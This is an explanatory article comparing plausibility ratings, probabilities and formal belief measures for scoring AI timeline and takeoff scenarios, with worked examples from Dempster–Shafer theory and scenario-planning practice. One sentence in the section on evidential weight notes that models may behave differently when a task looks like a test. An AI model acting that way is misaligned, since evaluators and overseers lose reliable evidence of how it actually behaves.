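# Scoring plausibility rather than probability in AI timeline and takeoff scenarios

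## What is a plausibility judgement, and how does it differ from a probability?

A plausibility judgement is a judgement of how believable a scenario is given present knowledge. It is not an estimate of how often such a scenario would come true. Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes write several scenarios for how the technology could develop and ask experts or readers to judge how plausible each one is, without asking for the percentage chance that it will happen. They took this practice from scenario planning, a method more than 50 years old that companies and governments use to think about the distant future. Scenario planners have never agreed on what "plausible" means.

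### Timelines, takeoff and scenarios

An AI timeline is a view of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the date depends heavily on the level chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about something more demanding, machines that outperform humans at every task. The median answer to a 2023 survey gave even odds of such machines by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in a similar 2022 survey. The 2023 survey's median for the full automation of human labour was 2116. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, whose definition of AGI is less demanding, moved their median from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in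 early 2026.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last many years and a fast one months. People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research, the research speeds up, and the resulting better systems take over more of it. Tom Davidson built a model of this loop in 2023 for the funder Open Philanthropy. The model calculates a spread of takeoff speeds from how well AI can stand in for human researchers, how quickly hardware gets cheaper and how quickly training becomes more efficient. Sarma and colleagues report that, under a wide range of assumptions, the move from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace the researchers may take a few years rather than decades. Takeoff speed is a separate question from timeline, so a person can expect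 human-level AI to come late and still expect a fast takeoff.

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold and is usually written as one of a set. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) combined definitions from the literature into one, in which a scenario concerns the future, deals with external forces, is possible and plausible, and takes the form of a narrative. By that definition, a description of an implausible future hardly counts as a scenario.

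People also judge plausibility while they are still building scenarios. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, called Intuitive Logics. Participants choose an issue, list the forces that drive it and group those forces into clusters of cause and effect. For each cluster, they name the two most extreme outcomes that are "yet still plausible". They then cross the two clusters with the most uncertainty and impact to make a grid of four boxes, and write a story for each box. A planner could make four AI scenarios by crossing an early or late arrival of AGI with a slow or fast takeoff. The participants' sense of what is plausible would have set how early the early arrival is and how fast the fast takeoff is before anyone wrote a story.

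### Four out of five for both

Suppose a reader sees two scenarios, one in which takeoff lasts ten years and one in which it is over within a year. If the reader finds good reasons for each, they can reasonably rate both 4 out of 5 for plausibility. But they cannot give each an 80% probability, because the scenarios exclude each other and their probabilities can add up to at most 100%. If the fast takeoff gets 80%, only 20% is left for every other outcome, including a three-year takeoff and no takeoff at all.

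*Looking for plausibility* (2010), one of several attempts to give plausibility exact rules, explicitly allows two claims that cannot both be true to both be fully plausible, so their scores may sum to more than 1. An 80% probability of a fast takeoff implies a 20% probability that there won't be one, but a low plausibility score for a fast takeoff doesn't determine the score for its denial, since the reader may have little reason to believe either.

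Rescaling plausibility scores doesn't turn them into probabilities, because the result depends on how many scenarios the author writes. If a reader gives a fast takeoff scenario and a slow one a 4 each, rescaling makes each 50%. If the author then splits the fast scenario into two versions, one in which a company is in the lead and another in which a government is, the reader may give each of those a 4 as well. Rescaling the three equal scores gives fast takeoff two thirds of the total, though nothing about AI has changed. A reader who had started from probabilities would have divided the 50% for fast takeoff between its two versions and left slow takeoff at 50%.

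Probabilities can also be checked against outcomes. If a forecaster is good, about four in five of the events they give 80% should happen. Plausibility scores cannot be checked this way, because if takeoff turns out to be fast, the score of 4 for slow takeoff was not necessarily a mistake. For AGI, this advantage of probabilities is smaller than it looks because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts to check them against.

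### A pass mark, a score or a ranking

So far "plausible" has meant a grade on a scale. Many scenario writers use it as a simpler pass-or-fail test and keep any scenario that could occur. *Polyscene* (2026), which treats scenario writing as a planning problem, takes this rule from Wilson and identifies two conditions in it. The actor must be able to carry out each action at that point in the story, and the action must make sense there. A cartel may be able to impose an embargo, for example, but the story must also give it a reason to. *Polyscene* therefore requires that each action serve a goal of the actor, that each event connect causally to the rest, and that the story not loop back on itself. This pass-or-fail test is only as good as the goals that the analyst has written down for each actor.

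A user can conclude from a pass mark that a scenario deserves a place in the set, but not which of two passing scenarios is better supported. In a statement that *The Scenario Culture* (2019) reproduces, the British network company National Grid declines to put probabilities on its energy scenarios and adds, "We like to believe each scenario is equally plausible". This makes better sense as a report that all the scenarios passed than as a claim that they have equal odds. National Grid goes on to say that the scenarios together "define an envelope within which the true future lies". A pass mark is no evidence for that claim, because every scenario in a set can be possible while the real future falls outside the range they cover.

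A graded score allows comparison. If slow takeoff gets a 4 and fast takeoff a 2, the judge sees more support for slow takeoff, and if every scenario in a set gets a 2, the writers have probably missed something. But judges need to agree on what each score means. Otherwise, two judges who see the same support for a scenario may give it different scores. Anyone who averages the scores also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

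It must also be clear what a plausibility score measures. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) addresses this problem for simulations in which language models play people. It starts from a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a plausible hypothesis is one we have some reason to believe even before we test it. Researchers had been backing their simulations with believability ratings from human annotators, but even experienced researchers found it hard to say what those ratings supported. The paper proposes a scale tied to things a reader can inspect, such as the kind of evidence behind a model's settings. Ratings of AI scenarios have the same problem whenever raters are asked only "how plausible?"

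With a ranking, judges only put the scenarios in order, so they need not agree on what a score of 4 means. But a ranking contains less information than scores do. The top scenario may be only the best of a poor set, and the gap between first and second place may be tiny or huge. The top scenario may also be unlikely to happen. Among six mutually exclusive futures, it might have a probability of one fifth. The order of plausibility may even differ from the order of probability. By the conjunction rule, adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, but the detail may be what makes a reader believe it.

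Ordinary language makes it easy for writers to shift between these uses. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, observes that "plausible" does not separate what can happen from what might happen and what will. He also sees a difficulty in scenarios, which he calls plausibility squared because the reader has to judge what would be plausible inside an imagined world that is itself only a more or less plausible successor to ours. Takeoff scenarios require many such judgements. For example, whether a government would seize a laboratory in the third month of a fast takeoff depends on what people would do in a world that nobody has lived in.

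### Definitions from scenario research

In November 2009, Cynthia Selin and Arnim Wiek brought scholars and practitioners to Arizona State University for the *Plausibility Project Workshop* to discuss the term "plausibility". Each later published a paper on the term with other co-authors, and the two papers have different aims.

In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) propose a practical way to test whether a scenario is plausible. They argue that knowledge about the future needs different quality standards from knowledge about the past and present, and that the right standard depends on what the knowledge is for. For scenarios they propose "sufficient plausibility", which a scenario has when there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". They turn this into a set of indications that an assessor can look for, and demonstrate the approach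 on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. They also distinguish plausibility from consistency and desirability. A scenario can be both consistent and desirable without any evidence that it could happen.

This is a threshold, but a stricter one than bare possibility, because it requires evidence as well as the absence of a contradiction. Assessors still have to judge how much evidence is enough, which is harder for AI than for city planning. Planners in Phoenix can draw on the city's past and on other cities. No society has been through a takeoff, so the evidence for a takeoff scenario has to concern its parts, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research or whether chip supply could keep pace. An assessor can find each part occurrable and still doubt that the whole scenario is.

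*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) examines how the two terms came to be opposed, and *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible* (Eidinow and Ramirez) retells that history. "Plausibility" had a slight connotation of salesmanship from the beginning; one of its earliest recorded senses, from 1558, is "the disposition to approve". "Probability" began to take on a separate meaning at the end of the seventeenth century, when Locke and others used it for inference from insufficient experience, and in the eighteenth century it became something to calculate. Bayes then brought subjective belief into probability in the same century, and the distinction blurred again.

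Scenario planners inherited this confusion and split into schools over it. Planners at the oil company Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because probabilities require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and they did not believe anyone could write such a list for the distant future. Practitioners of cross-impact analysis needed probabilities because they work out how one event would change the chances of others. Ramírez and Selin think that treating this as an either/or choice has been unproductive. They found that each camp tended to overlook the strengths of the other's approach, and they propose a richer set of combinations, though they call their findings tentative. This history shows that both words concern belief based on incomplete evidence, but they are not interchangeable, because a Bayesian's degrees of belief must add up to 1, while the scores of the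 reader with two 4s need not add up to any fixed total.

Risk analysts have made likelihood part of the definition of plausibility. *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviews how the field uses the term and concludes that it combines how likely an outcome is with how good the knowledge behind that judgement is. The paper recommends stating the two separately, with likelihood as an imprecise probability (a range such as 10% to 40%) and knowledge as strong or weak. In a 2019 talk on food safety, *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Terje Aven similarly described food as safe if the judged probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge supporting that probability is strong enough.

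Applied to AI, the proposal exposes a weakness in single scores. Two readers may both give fast takeoff a 3 for very different reasons. One may think it rather likely but on thin evidence, while the other thinks it unlikely but sees solid evidence for the mechanism. The proposal also makes likelihood part of plausibility, whereas many scenario writers were drawn to the word because it let them leave likelihood out.

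In practice, people asked to judge plausibility may still be judging likelihood. Derbyshire and colleagues asked participants to give extreme values for outcomes such as British deaths from further waves of coronavirus. Some had to give values that were still "probable", others values that were still "plausible", and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. A third group, whose prompt was "surprising", gave more extreme values. Follow-up analysis showed that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. The experiment concerned single quantities, not whole stories about AI, but it gives reason to doubt that plausibility ratings exclude likelihood.

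Plausibility has no agreed definition. Urueña López (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, found no consensus on what the term means or how to apply it, and suggested that it serves both to screen out some futures and to help people imagine others. Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026), in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, lean towards the second use. For them, plausibility concerns whether people can picture a future, share it and act on it, and probability remains essential.

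Scenario writers prefer plausibility mainly because their scenarios seldom cover every case and are too specific to come true exactly. *The Scenario Culture* gives the example of an electricity price, which will almost certainly not follow the path in any scenario, so a probability for that path would be hard to assign and arguably meaningless. Scenario writers also have a practical motive, since defence planners, as Sarma and colleagues note, prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without waiting for agreement on how likely they are.

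## Can plausibility be given exact rules?

A reader can rate both fast and slow takeoff 4 out of 5 for plausibility without contradiction, but it is hard to say what those ratings commit the reader to. Several formal theories offer an answer. Each allows rival outcomes to score highly together and replaces "how plausible?" with a more exact question for the judge.

### Mass, belief and Dempster–Shafer plausibility

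Dempster–Shafer theory began with a 1967 paper by Dempster, which Glenn Shafer expanded into a book in 1976. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002), a survey for Sandia National Laboratories, illustrates the theory's appeal with a system that has failed because of one of three components. An expert thinks there is a 0.3 chance that component A is the cause and knows nothing about B and C. A conventional analyst could split the remaining 0.7 evenly and report 0.35 for each, which is more precise than the expert's knowledge justifies. Dempster–Shafer theory lets the expert assign the 0.7 to "B or C" without splitting it.

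The judge has one unit of evidence to share out among sets of outcomes. The share that goes to a set is its mass. Masses lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. Mass on a set counts for the set as a whole and favours none of its members. Two measures follow for any claim A:

- Belief, Bel(A), is the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside A.
- Dempster–Shafer plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets that share at least one outcome with A.

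In Dempster–Shafer theory, belief in a claim A is the share of the evidence that supports A, and the plausibility of A, written Pl(A), is the share that does not contradict A. So Pl(A) equals 1 minus the belief in "not A".

Suppose a judge divides the possible arrival times of human-level AI into early, middle and late. The judge assigns 0.3 to early, 0.1 to late, and 0.3 to "early or middle", for evidence that counts against a late arrival but doesn't favor either of the other two. The remaining 0.3 goes to "any", to reflect the relevant evidence the judge thinks is missing.

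| Arrival | Mass that supports it | Belief | Mass that does not contradict it | Dempster–Shafer plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Middle | none | 0 | 0.3 + 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.3 | 0.4 |

The last column sums to 1.9 and the beliefs sum to 0.4. If the judge had put all the mass on single outcomes, the two measures would be equal and would be ordinary probabilities.

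Splitting a scenario distorts rescaled ratings but not the scores here. If the author splits early arrival into a version led by a company and one led by a government, and the judge has no evidence about who will lead, each version gets 0.9 and early arrival as a whole stays at 0.9.

Suppose the reader's two 4s stand for a Dempster–Shafer plausibility of 0.8 each. Only 0.2 of the evidence then contradicts slow takeoff. Evidence for fast takeoff contradicts slow takeoff, so the belief in fast takeoff can be at most 0.2, and the same holds the other way round. Two high scores for rival scenarios therefore mean that there is little firm evidence for either, which is not what a reader who found good reasons for both meant. A judge who knows nothing puts all the mass on "any", which gives every scenario on the list, however odd, the top score of 1. In everyday speech a plausible scenario needs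 something in its favour, and Wiek and colleagues made that a condition of their "sufficient plausibility". A project that used Dempster–Shafer plausibility would have to report belief beside it, or readers would mistake missing evidence for support.

### What an expert means by 25%

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the theory to expert assessments of AI risk. "P(doom)" is the common name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance.

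The brief illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that one of the six sides has a star, so your belief in a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the Dempster–Shafer plausibility of a star is 4/6. If asked for a probability, you might reason from the three sides you have seen and say 1/3.

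For an expert on AI, Lohn writes the same information as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how certain the expert is that the event will occur and how certain the expert is that it won't. These two added questions can instead ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. Ignorance is 1 minus the sum of the two answers.

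Lohn tries this on an earlier study in which a group concerned about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. If an expert's view is written as [evidence for extinction, evidence against it, ignorance], a probability of 0.25 fits both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert has no ignorance and a good deal of evidence against extinction. The second knows almost nothing, and for them extinction has a Dempster–Shafer plausibility of 0.997. The two groups could even agree on the evidence for extinction, with a belief of 0.0005 each, if the sceptics' numbers were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The 250-fold gap in probability would then come entirely from how much evidence each group saw against extinction and how much each thought was missing. Nobody asked the groups for these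 separate numbers, so the example shows only what is arithmetically possible. Based on the arguments the two groups gave, Lohn thinks they more likely differed on the evidence for extinction as well.

Lohn's conversion from certainties to a probability is somewhat questionable. It divides the certainty for a claim by the sum of the certainties for and against it, which leaves out ignorance. For the die, this assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it gives a probability of 25% based on only 0.4% of the evidence. An expert who knows so little might reasonably decline to give a probability, or give a very wide range.

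### Dempster's rule for two experts

A project with several judges has to combine the masses they give to sets of outcomes. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one judge by each mass from another, then assigns the product to the outcomes that the two sets share. The products from pairs of sets that share no outcomes add up to the conflict, K. The rule discards these products and divides the rest by 1 − K, so that the masses again add up to 1.

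Suppose a second judge of AI timelines puts 0.5 on "middle or late" and 0.5 on "any". The first judge's 0.3 on "early or middle" times the second's 0.5 on "middle or late" gives 0.15, which goes to middle because it is the only outcome in both sets. The first judge's 0.3 on early and the second's 0.5 on "middle or late" share no outcome, so their product of 0.15 is conflict. No other pair conflicts, so the rule discards this 0.15 and divides the other products by 0.85. The Dempster–Shafer plausibility of early falls from 0.9 to 0.53, while that of middle rises from 0.6 to 0.71 and that of late from 0.4 to 0.47. Middle now has a belief of 0.18, although neither judge put any mass on it alone. This is sensible because one judge had evidence against late and the other had evidence against early.

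The rule's result depends heavily on how much each expert meant to leave undecided. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance in both cases, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and the rule gives a combined belief of 0.32. If the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the combined belief is 0.042. Someone who collected only the 15% and 20% figures could not tell which result to report.

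Dempster's rule also requires the judges' evidence to be independent. Sentz and Ferson point out that combining a judgement with itself produces a different judgement. If one forecaster has a belief of 0.3 in early arrival and leaves 0.7 on "any", ten such forecasters together reach a belief of 0.97. This would be right if each had separate evidence, but AI forecasters read much of the same material, and if all ten had read the same essay, the result would be badly wrong. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who judge shared evidence. This method raises each expert's masses to a power set by that expert's weight, then multiplies them, which gives something close to an average.

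### Zadeh's counterexample

Lotfi Zadeh criticized Dempster's rule in a 1984 review of Shafer's book, using the example of two doctors who agree that a brain tumour is very unlikely but disagree about everything else. Zadeh's numbers can also describe takeoff. One expert gives 0.99 to a fast takeoff and 0.01 to a moderate one, while the other gives 0.99 to a slow takeoff and 0.01 to a moderate one. The rule multiplies each of the first expert's numbers by each of the second's, and counts the product as conflict when the two outcomes differ. Fast and slow give 0.9801, and the two pairings of moderate with fast or slow give 0.0099 each, so the conflict totals 0.9999. Only the product for moderate and moderate, 0.0001, remains. The rule divides this by 1 − 0.9999, which gives exactly 1, so a moderate takeoff becomes certain even though each expert gave it only 0.01.

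*An introduction to DSmT* (2009) generalises the example and shows that the result is 1 however small the masses the two experts give to their shared outcome, provided both are positive. If each expert gave that outcome a chance of one in a million, the result would still be certainty.

Bayes' theorem has the same problem here, because these experts put all their mass on single outcomes, and in that case Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem does for independent evidence. The problem arises because the first expert gave slow takeoff zero mass and the second gave fast takeoff zero mass. If both experts are perfectly reliable, moderate takeoff is the only outcome left. Most people who heard them would instead conclude that at least one of them is unreliable.

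Most of the proposed repairs change what happens to the conflict:

- Discounting, which goes back to Shafer, lowers each expert's masses before the combination and moves the difference to "any".
- Yager's rule moves the conflict to "any" after the combination, so that disagreement counts as ignorance.
- Smets left the conflict where it was and read it as a sign that the true answer may not be on the list. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this as an open-world assumption.
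- Under the rule of Dubois and Prade, each conflicting product goes to the two outcomes jointly, so the 0.9801 becomes support for "fast or slow". *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* works Zadeh's case through in this way with masses of 0.9 and 0.1.
- Averaging takes the mean of the experts' masses and involves no multiplication.

Applied to the two takeoff experts, they give these values of Dempster–Shafer plausibility:

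| Method | Fast | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% discount for each expert, then Dempster's rule | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Yager | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Smets (0.9999 goes to "none of these") | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Averaging | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 |

The same two opinions can give moderate takeoff a value anywhere from 0.0001 to 1. A small discount removes the absurd result, which suggests that it came mostly from assuming the opinions were perfectly reliable. But someone has to choose the size of the discount. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects the idea that discounting beforehand can solve every such problem, and objects especially to analysts who discount only after seeing a result they dislike. Inagaki's rule also requires a choice. Its setting runs from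 Yager's answer to Dempster's and beyond, and Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified way to choose it. Zhang's rule, another proposed replacement, again gives certainty of moderate takeoff in this example.

Another defence is that Zadeh set up the problem wrongly. *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for the R statistics package dst, follows a 2005 argument by Haenni that the two doctors were choosing from different lists, since the first never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis. If the analyst gives each doctor a separate list and assumes only that one or the other diagnosis is correct, Dempster's rule leaves both main diagnoses at 0.99 and the tumour at 0.02, the same values as in the Dubois and Prade row. This looks like the best reading for takeoff, since nobody who hears two experts flatly contradict each other should keep assuming that both are right. However,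 takeoff speeds lie on a line, so a listener may suspect that the truth is somewhere between two confident extremes, and none of these rules takes that ordering into account.

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl (1990) concluded that Dempster–Shafer theory was a poor basis for decisions but a rich language for describing evidence. Pearl interpreted belief in a claim as the probability that the evidence proves it, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. Dempster's rule then gives the probability of a proof on the condition that the pieces of evidence do not contradict each other. Pearl could justify that condition in diagnosis, where the evidence comes from one real state of affairs, but normally not in prediction, which is what AI scenarios are for. Belief functions also cannot express some simple states of knowledge. For example, a judge might know only that early,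 middle and late arrival each have at most an even chance. Giving each a belief of 0 and a Dempster–Shafer plausibility of 0.5 would require a mass of 0.5 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1. If Pearl is right, a scenario project would do better to publish each judge's masses than one combined score.

### Possibility theory

Possibility theory is much less work for the judge, who gives each outcome its own grade from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). At least one outcome must get a 1. The grade of "A or B" is the larger of the two grades, as *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* sets out. Fast and slow takeoff can therefore both get a 1, and in that case "fast or slow" also gets a 1.

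*Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) states that Dempster–Shafer plausibility is a possibility measure exactly when the evidence is nested, meaning that each set with mass lies inside the next larger one. The timeline judge's evidence is not nested, because "late" is not inside "early or middle". If the judge moved the 0.1 from "late" to "any", the sets would be nested, and the values would be 1 for early, 0.7 for middle and 0.4 for late. "Middle or late" would then get 0.7, the larger of the values for middle and late.

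The rule that something must get a 1 is a useful check on a set of scenarios. If a judge gives every scenario in the set a low grade, something outside the set must be fully possible, and the scenario writers should look for it. The drawback of this simplicity is that a judge can grade ten scenarios as fully possible without indicating which has better support.

### Potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle, who developed his theory in the 1940s and 1950s, measured a scenario's plausibility by how little it would surprise the person judging it if it came true. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* begins the judge's question with "How surprised would I be if this outcome actually occurred" and adds the condition that the judge still sees the world as he or she does today. Answers run from no surprise, for outcomes that seem perfectly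 possible, to complete astonishment.

Shackle wanted the scale for choosing between strategies. The decision-maker imagines the outcomes of each strategy and considers how surprising each would be and how large a gain or loss it would bring. Taking both into account, one gain and one loss stand out most for each strategy. Shackle called these the focus outcomes, and the decision-maker compares strategies by them alone. Derbyshire sees a similar focus on a few striking outcomes in Intuitive Logics, which uses extreme but plausible ones. Shackle himself wrote of an "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios in a letter to Michael Jefferson, then the company's chief economist.

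Derbyshire gives two reasons why scenario planners should adopt the theory. One is that some decisions, which Shackle called crucial, change the circumstances in which people make them and so can never be repeated. Shell's decision to cut capacity before the oil crises of the 1970s was one example. There are no similar trials from which to calculate a frequency for such a decision. A government deciding during a takeoff whether to stop a laboratory would be in the same position. This argument works against probabilities based on frequencies, but many forecasters use a probability to express only their own degree of belief, which doesn't require trials.

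The second reason is meant to apply to them as well. Suppose a forecaster has spread 100% over fast, moderate and slow takeoff and then hears of a fourth possibility, a takeoff that starts fast and stalls. The forecaster has to take probability away from the first three to make room for it, while a judge who scores surprise can add a fourth score without changing the others.

The obvious reply is to keep some probability for "something else" and take the new outcome's share from that. A forecaster who keeps 15% back can move 5% to the stalled takeoff and leave the other three scenarios alone. Shackle answered that such a reserve merely admits that the list is incomplete, and that the forecaster still has to revise the numbers whenever something emerges from it. Neither point shows that a reserve is impossible. Shackle does have a case on the size of the reserve, because nothing tells the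 forecaster whether 15% is right. Derbyshire goes too far in claiming that Shackle's arguments can settle the debate between plausibility and probability. They show that surprise is easier to use with an unfinished list, which is a real advantage for AI scenarios because scenario writers keep thinking of new ones.

Shackle's theory competed for a time with subjective expected utility, the theory that people should weigh outcomes by their own probabilities, but it lost. One historian of the dispute, cited by Derbyshire, attributes this largely to Shackle's unwillingness to engage with opponents. Shackle's question may still matter in practice, because "surprising" drew more extreme values than "plausible" in the coronavirus experiment. A survey that asks how surprising AI scenarios are may well get different answers from one that asks how plausible they are.

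### Can added detail raise plausibility?

In *Plausibility Measures*, Friedman and Halpern (2013) looked for what all these systems have in common. They start from a set of possible worlds and assign a plausibility value to every group of worlds. The values can be numbers or anything else that is partly ordered, with the highest value for the group of all worlds and the lowest for the empty group. Because the order is only partial, a judge may leave two scenarios unranked against each other, which no five-point scale allows. Probability, belief functions and possibility measures all fit this definition, as do rankings that treat a group of worlds as exactly as surprising as its least surprising member. Dempster–Shafer plausibility is also a special case, though Friedman and Halpern warn that the shared word reflects no deeper connection.

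The one added axiom is monotonicity: if every world in group A is also in group B, then B is at least as plausible as A. Adding a detail to a story removes worlds. Every world with a fast takeoff led by a company is also a world with a fast takeoff, so the detailed story cannot be more plausible than the plain one. Each system follows this rule. Any evidence compatible with a company-led fast takeoff is also compatible with a fast takeoff. In possibility theory, a group's grade is the highest grade among its worlds, and removing worlds cannot raise it. In rankings of surprise, a group's surprise is the lowest among its worlds, and removing worlds cannot lower it.

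Adding details to a story can never raise its plausibility, just as it can never raise its probability, but plausibility often stays the same where probability would fall. If ten independent details each have a 90% chance, a story with all ten has a probability of about 35%. In possibility theory, the same story keeps a grade of 1 as long as some world that contains all ten details is fully possible. Dempster–Shafer plausibility also doesn't fall until there is evidence against a detail. A twenty-page scenario can therefore score as high as its one-line summary, which suits authors who need detail to make a future vivid, but the high score is not a sign that the details will come true.

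The axiom also provides a test for real ratings. If judges give a scenario a higher score after its author adds details, the scores are not a measure of any of these kinds. The test is worth running on plausibility ratings because people often break the conjunction rule when they judge probabilities. Ratings that fail could still measure something else. Friedman and Halpern mention quantities for which the axiom need not hold, such as how happy someone would be to learn that the true world is in a given group. How well a story explains its ending may be another, but ratings of that would not show how believable it is that the events will happen.

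### How complete is the evidence?

A judge can also ask how much of the relevant evidence they have, which the economist John Maynard Keynes called evidential weight. In *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde (2023) illustrate this with Miss Julie, who bets on tennis. In one match she knows both players well and expects a close contest. In another she has never heard of either. She may give each player a 50% chance in both matches, but she has far more evidence in the first, and many people would bet only on that one.

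Derbyshire and colleagues use weight to rank the forces behind the scenarios, not the scenarios themselves. Planners who use Intuitive Logics look for the most uncertain factors, but the literature contained little on what "uncertain" means there. Derbyshire and colleagues propose judging each factor by how complete the evidence is on whether it will end up nearer its low or its high extreme. Planners sort this evidence into three kinds: evidence that is available and conclusive, evidence that is available but leaves the outcome open, and evidence about forces that nobody has yet imagined. Planners can only guess how much room there is for these unimagined forces. The two factors with the least complete evidence become the axes of the grid.

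An AI project might compare the supply of chips, for which there are past figures and announced factories, with the response of governments to a takeoff, for which there is no precedent. It would then build its grid on the government response. This would counter the habit of writing scenarios around whatever has the best data. Derbyshire and colleagues warn of this habit with the example of Nokia, which had plenty of evidence about what its customers valued but little about the touchscreen phones that displaced it.

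New evidence can lower weight if it reveals how much more there is to know. Learning that models behave differently when a task looks like a test, for example, might lower the weight behind forecasts that rely on tests. Lohn proposes almost the same measure, which is to ask experts what fraction of the necessary information they know. The Keynes-based version has no formula, however. When one factor has more conclusive evidence than another but also more room for surprises, Derbyshire and colleagues leave the planning group to decide by debate.

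### Use in AI scenario projects

Lohn wrote in May 2026 that he had not yet seen belief and Dempster–Shafer plausibility explored for AI risk. The examples in the brief use invented experts or reinterpret probabilities that other people had given. He adds that the researchers who made the extinction forecasts have since called for giving more weight to alternative frameworks, including belief and plausibility.

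One obstacle is the work of assigning mass to so many possible sets, which number seven for three outcomes and 1,023 for ten. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Zadeh (1986) thought the theory was hard to master as its literature presented it. Lohn's two extra questions avoid most of this work by treating each scenario as a yes or no, but a project that asked them about every scenario in a set would have to check that the answers were consistent. For example, a judge who reports a belief of 0.6 in fast takeoff cannot also report that only 0.2 of the evidence counts against slow takeoff.

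Lohn concedes that the new numbers may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had far more practice with probabilities, though he also thinks people may find it easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of the expert's claims. Existing ratings can't be used to test which numbers are more accurate, because a 4 out of 5 from an old survey could reflect either strong evidence for a scenario or a lack of evidence against it, and no formula can recover which one the judge meant.

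## How do AI scenario projects decide which futures are plausible?

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have each published scenarios for AI up to about 2030. They treated plausibility as a threshold that a scenario either met or did not, and none used Dempster–Shafer theory or any other formal measure of it. How much it means that a scenario met the threshold depends on who judged it, at what stage and by what rule. The projects also left out many futures for reasons unrelated to plausibility.

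### Morphological analysis with three factors

Two of the projects used morphological analysis. The analyst lists the main uncertain factors, gives each a few possible states, and treats every combination of states as a candidate scenario. Each added yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations, so there are soon far too many. They are usually reduced with a cross-consistency assessment, in which someone checks whether each pair of states could hold in the same world and removes every combination containing a pair that could not.

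Three yes-or-no factors give eight combinations: whether AI automates AI research, whether the United States and China enter an escalating race over AI, and whether they join a safety treaty. A panel might rule out combinations that have both a race and a treaty, and those that have a race without automated research, on the grounds that governments would not race for a technology that improves slowly.

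| Automated research | Rivalry | Treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Stays |
| No | No | Yes | Stays |
| No | Yes | No | Out: rivalry without automated research |
| No | Yes | Yes | Out under both rules |
| Yes | No | No | Stays |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stays |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stays |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Out: rivalry alongside a treaty |

Five combinations remain. If the panel drops the rule about automated research, a sixth remains too, in which a race happens with neither automated research nor a treaty. That extra scenario could change a government's plans, because it allows a race to start before AI has automated research. In the first five, a race happens only where AI has already automated research, so officials who saw only those might treat automated research as their early warning and relax until it arrives.

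Both rules are open to doubt. Governments could start racing years before anyone has automated research, because they expect it. Rivals can also sign agreements. In the most cooperative outcome in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), countries agree on shared standards for AI while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue. A panel that accepted that rivals can sign agreements would drop the treaty rule instead and end up with a different set of six combinations.

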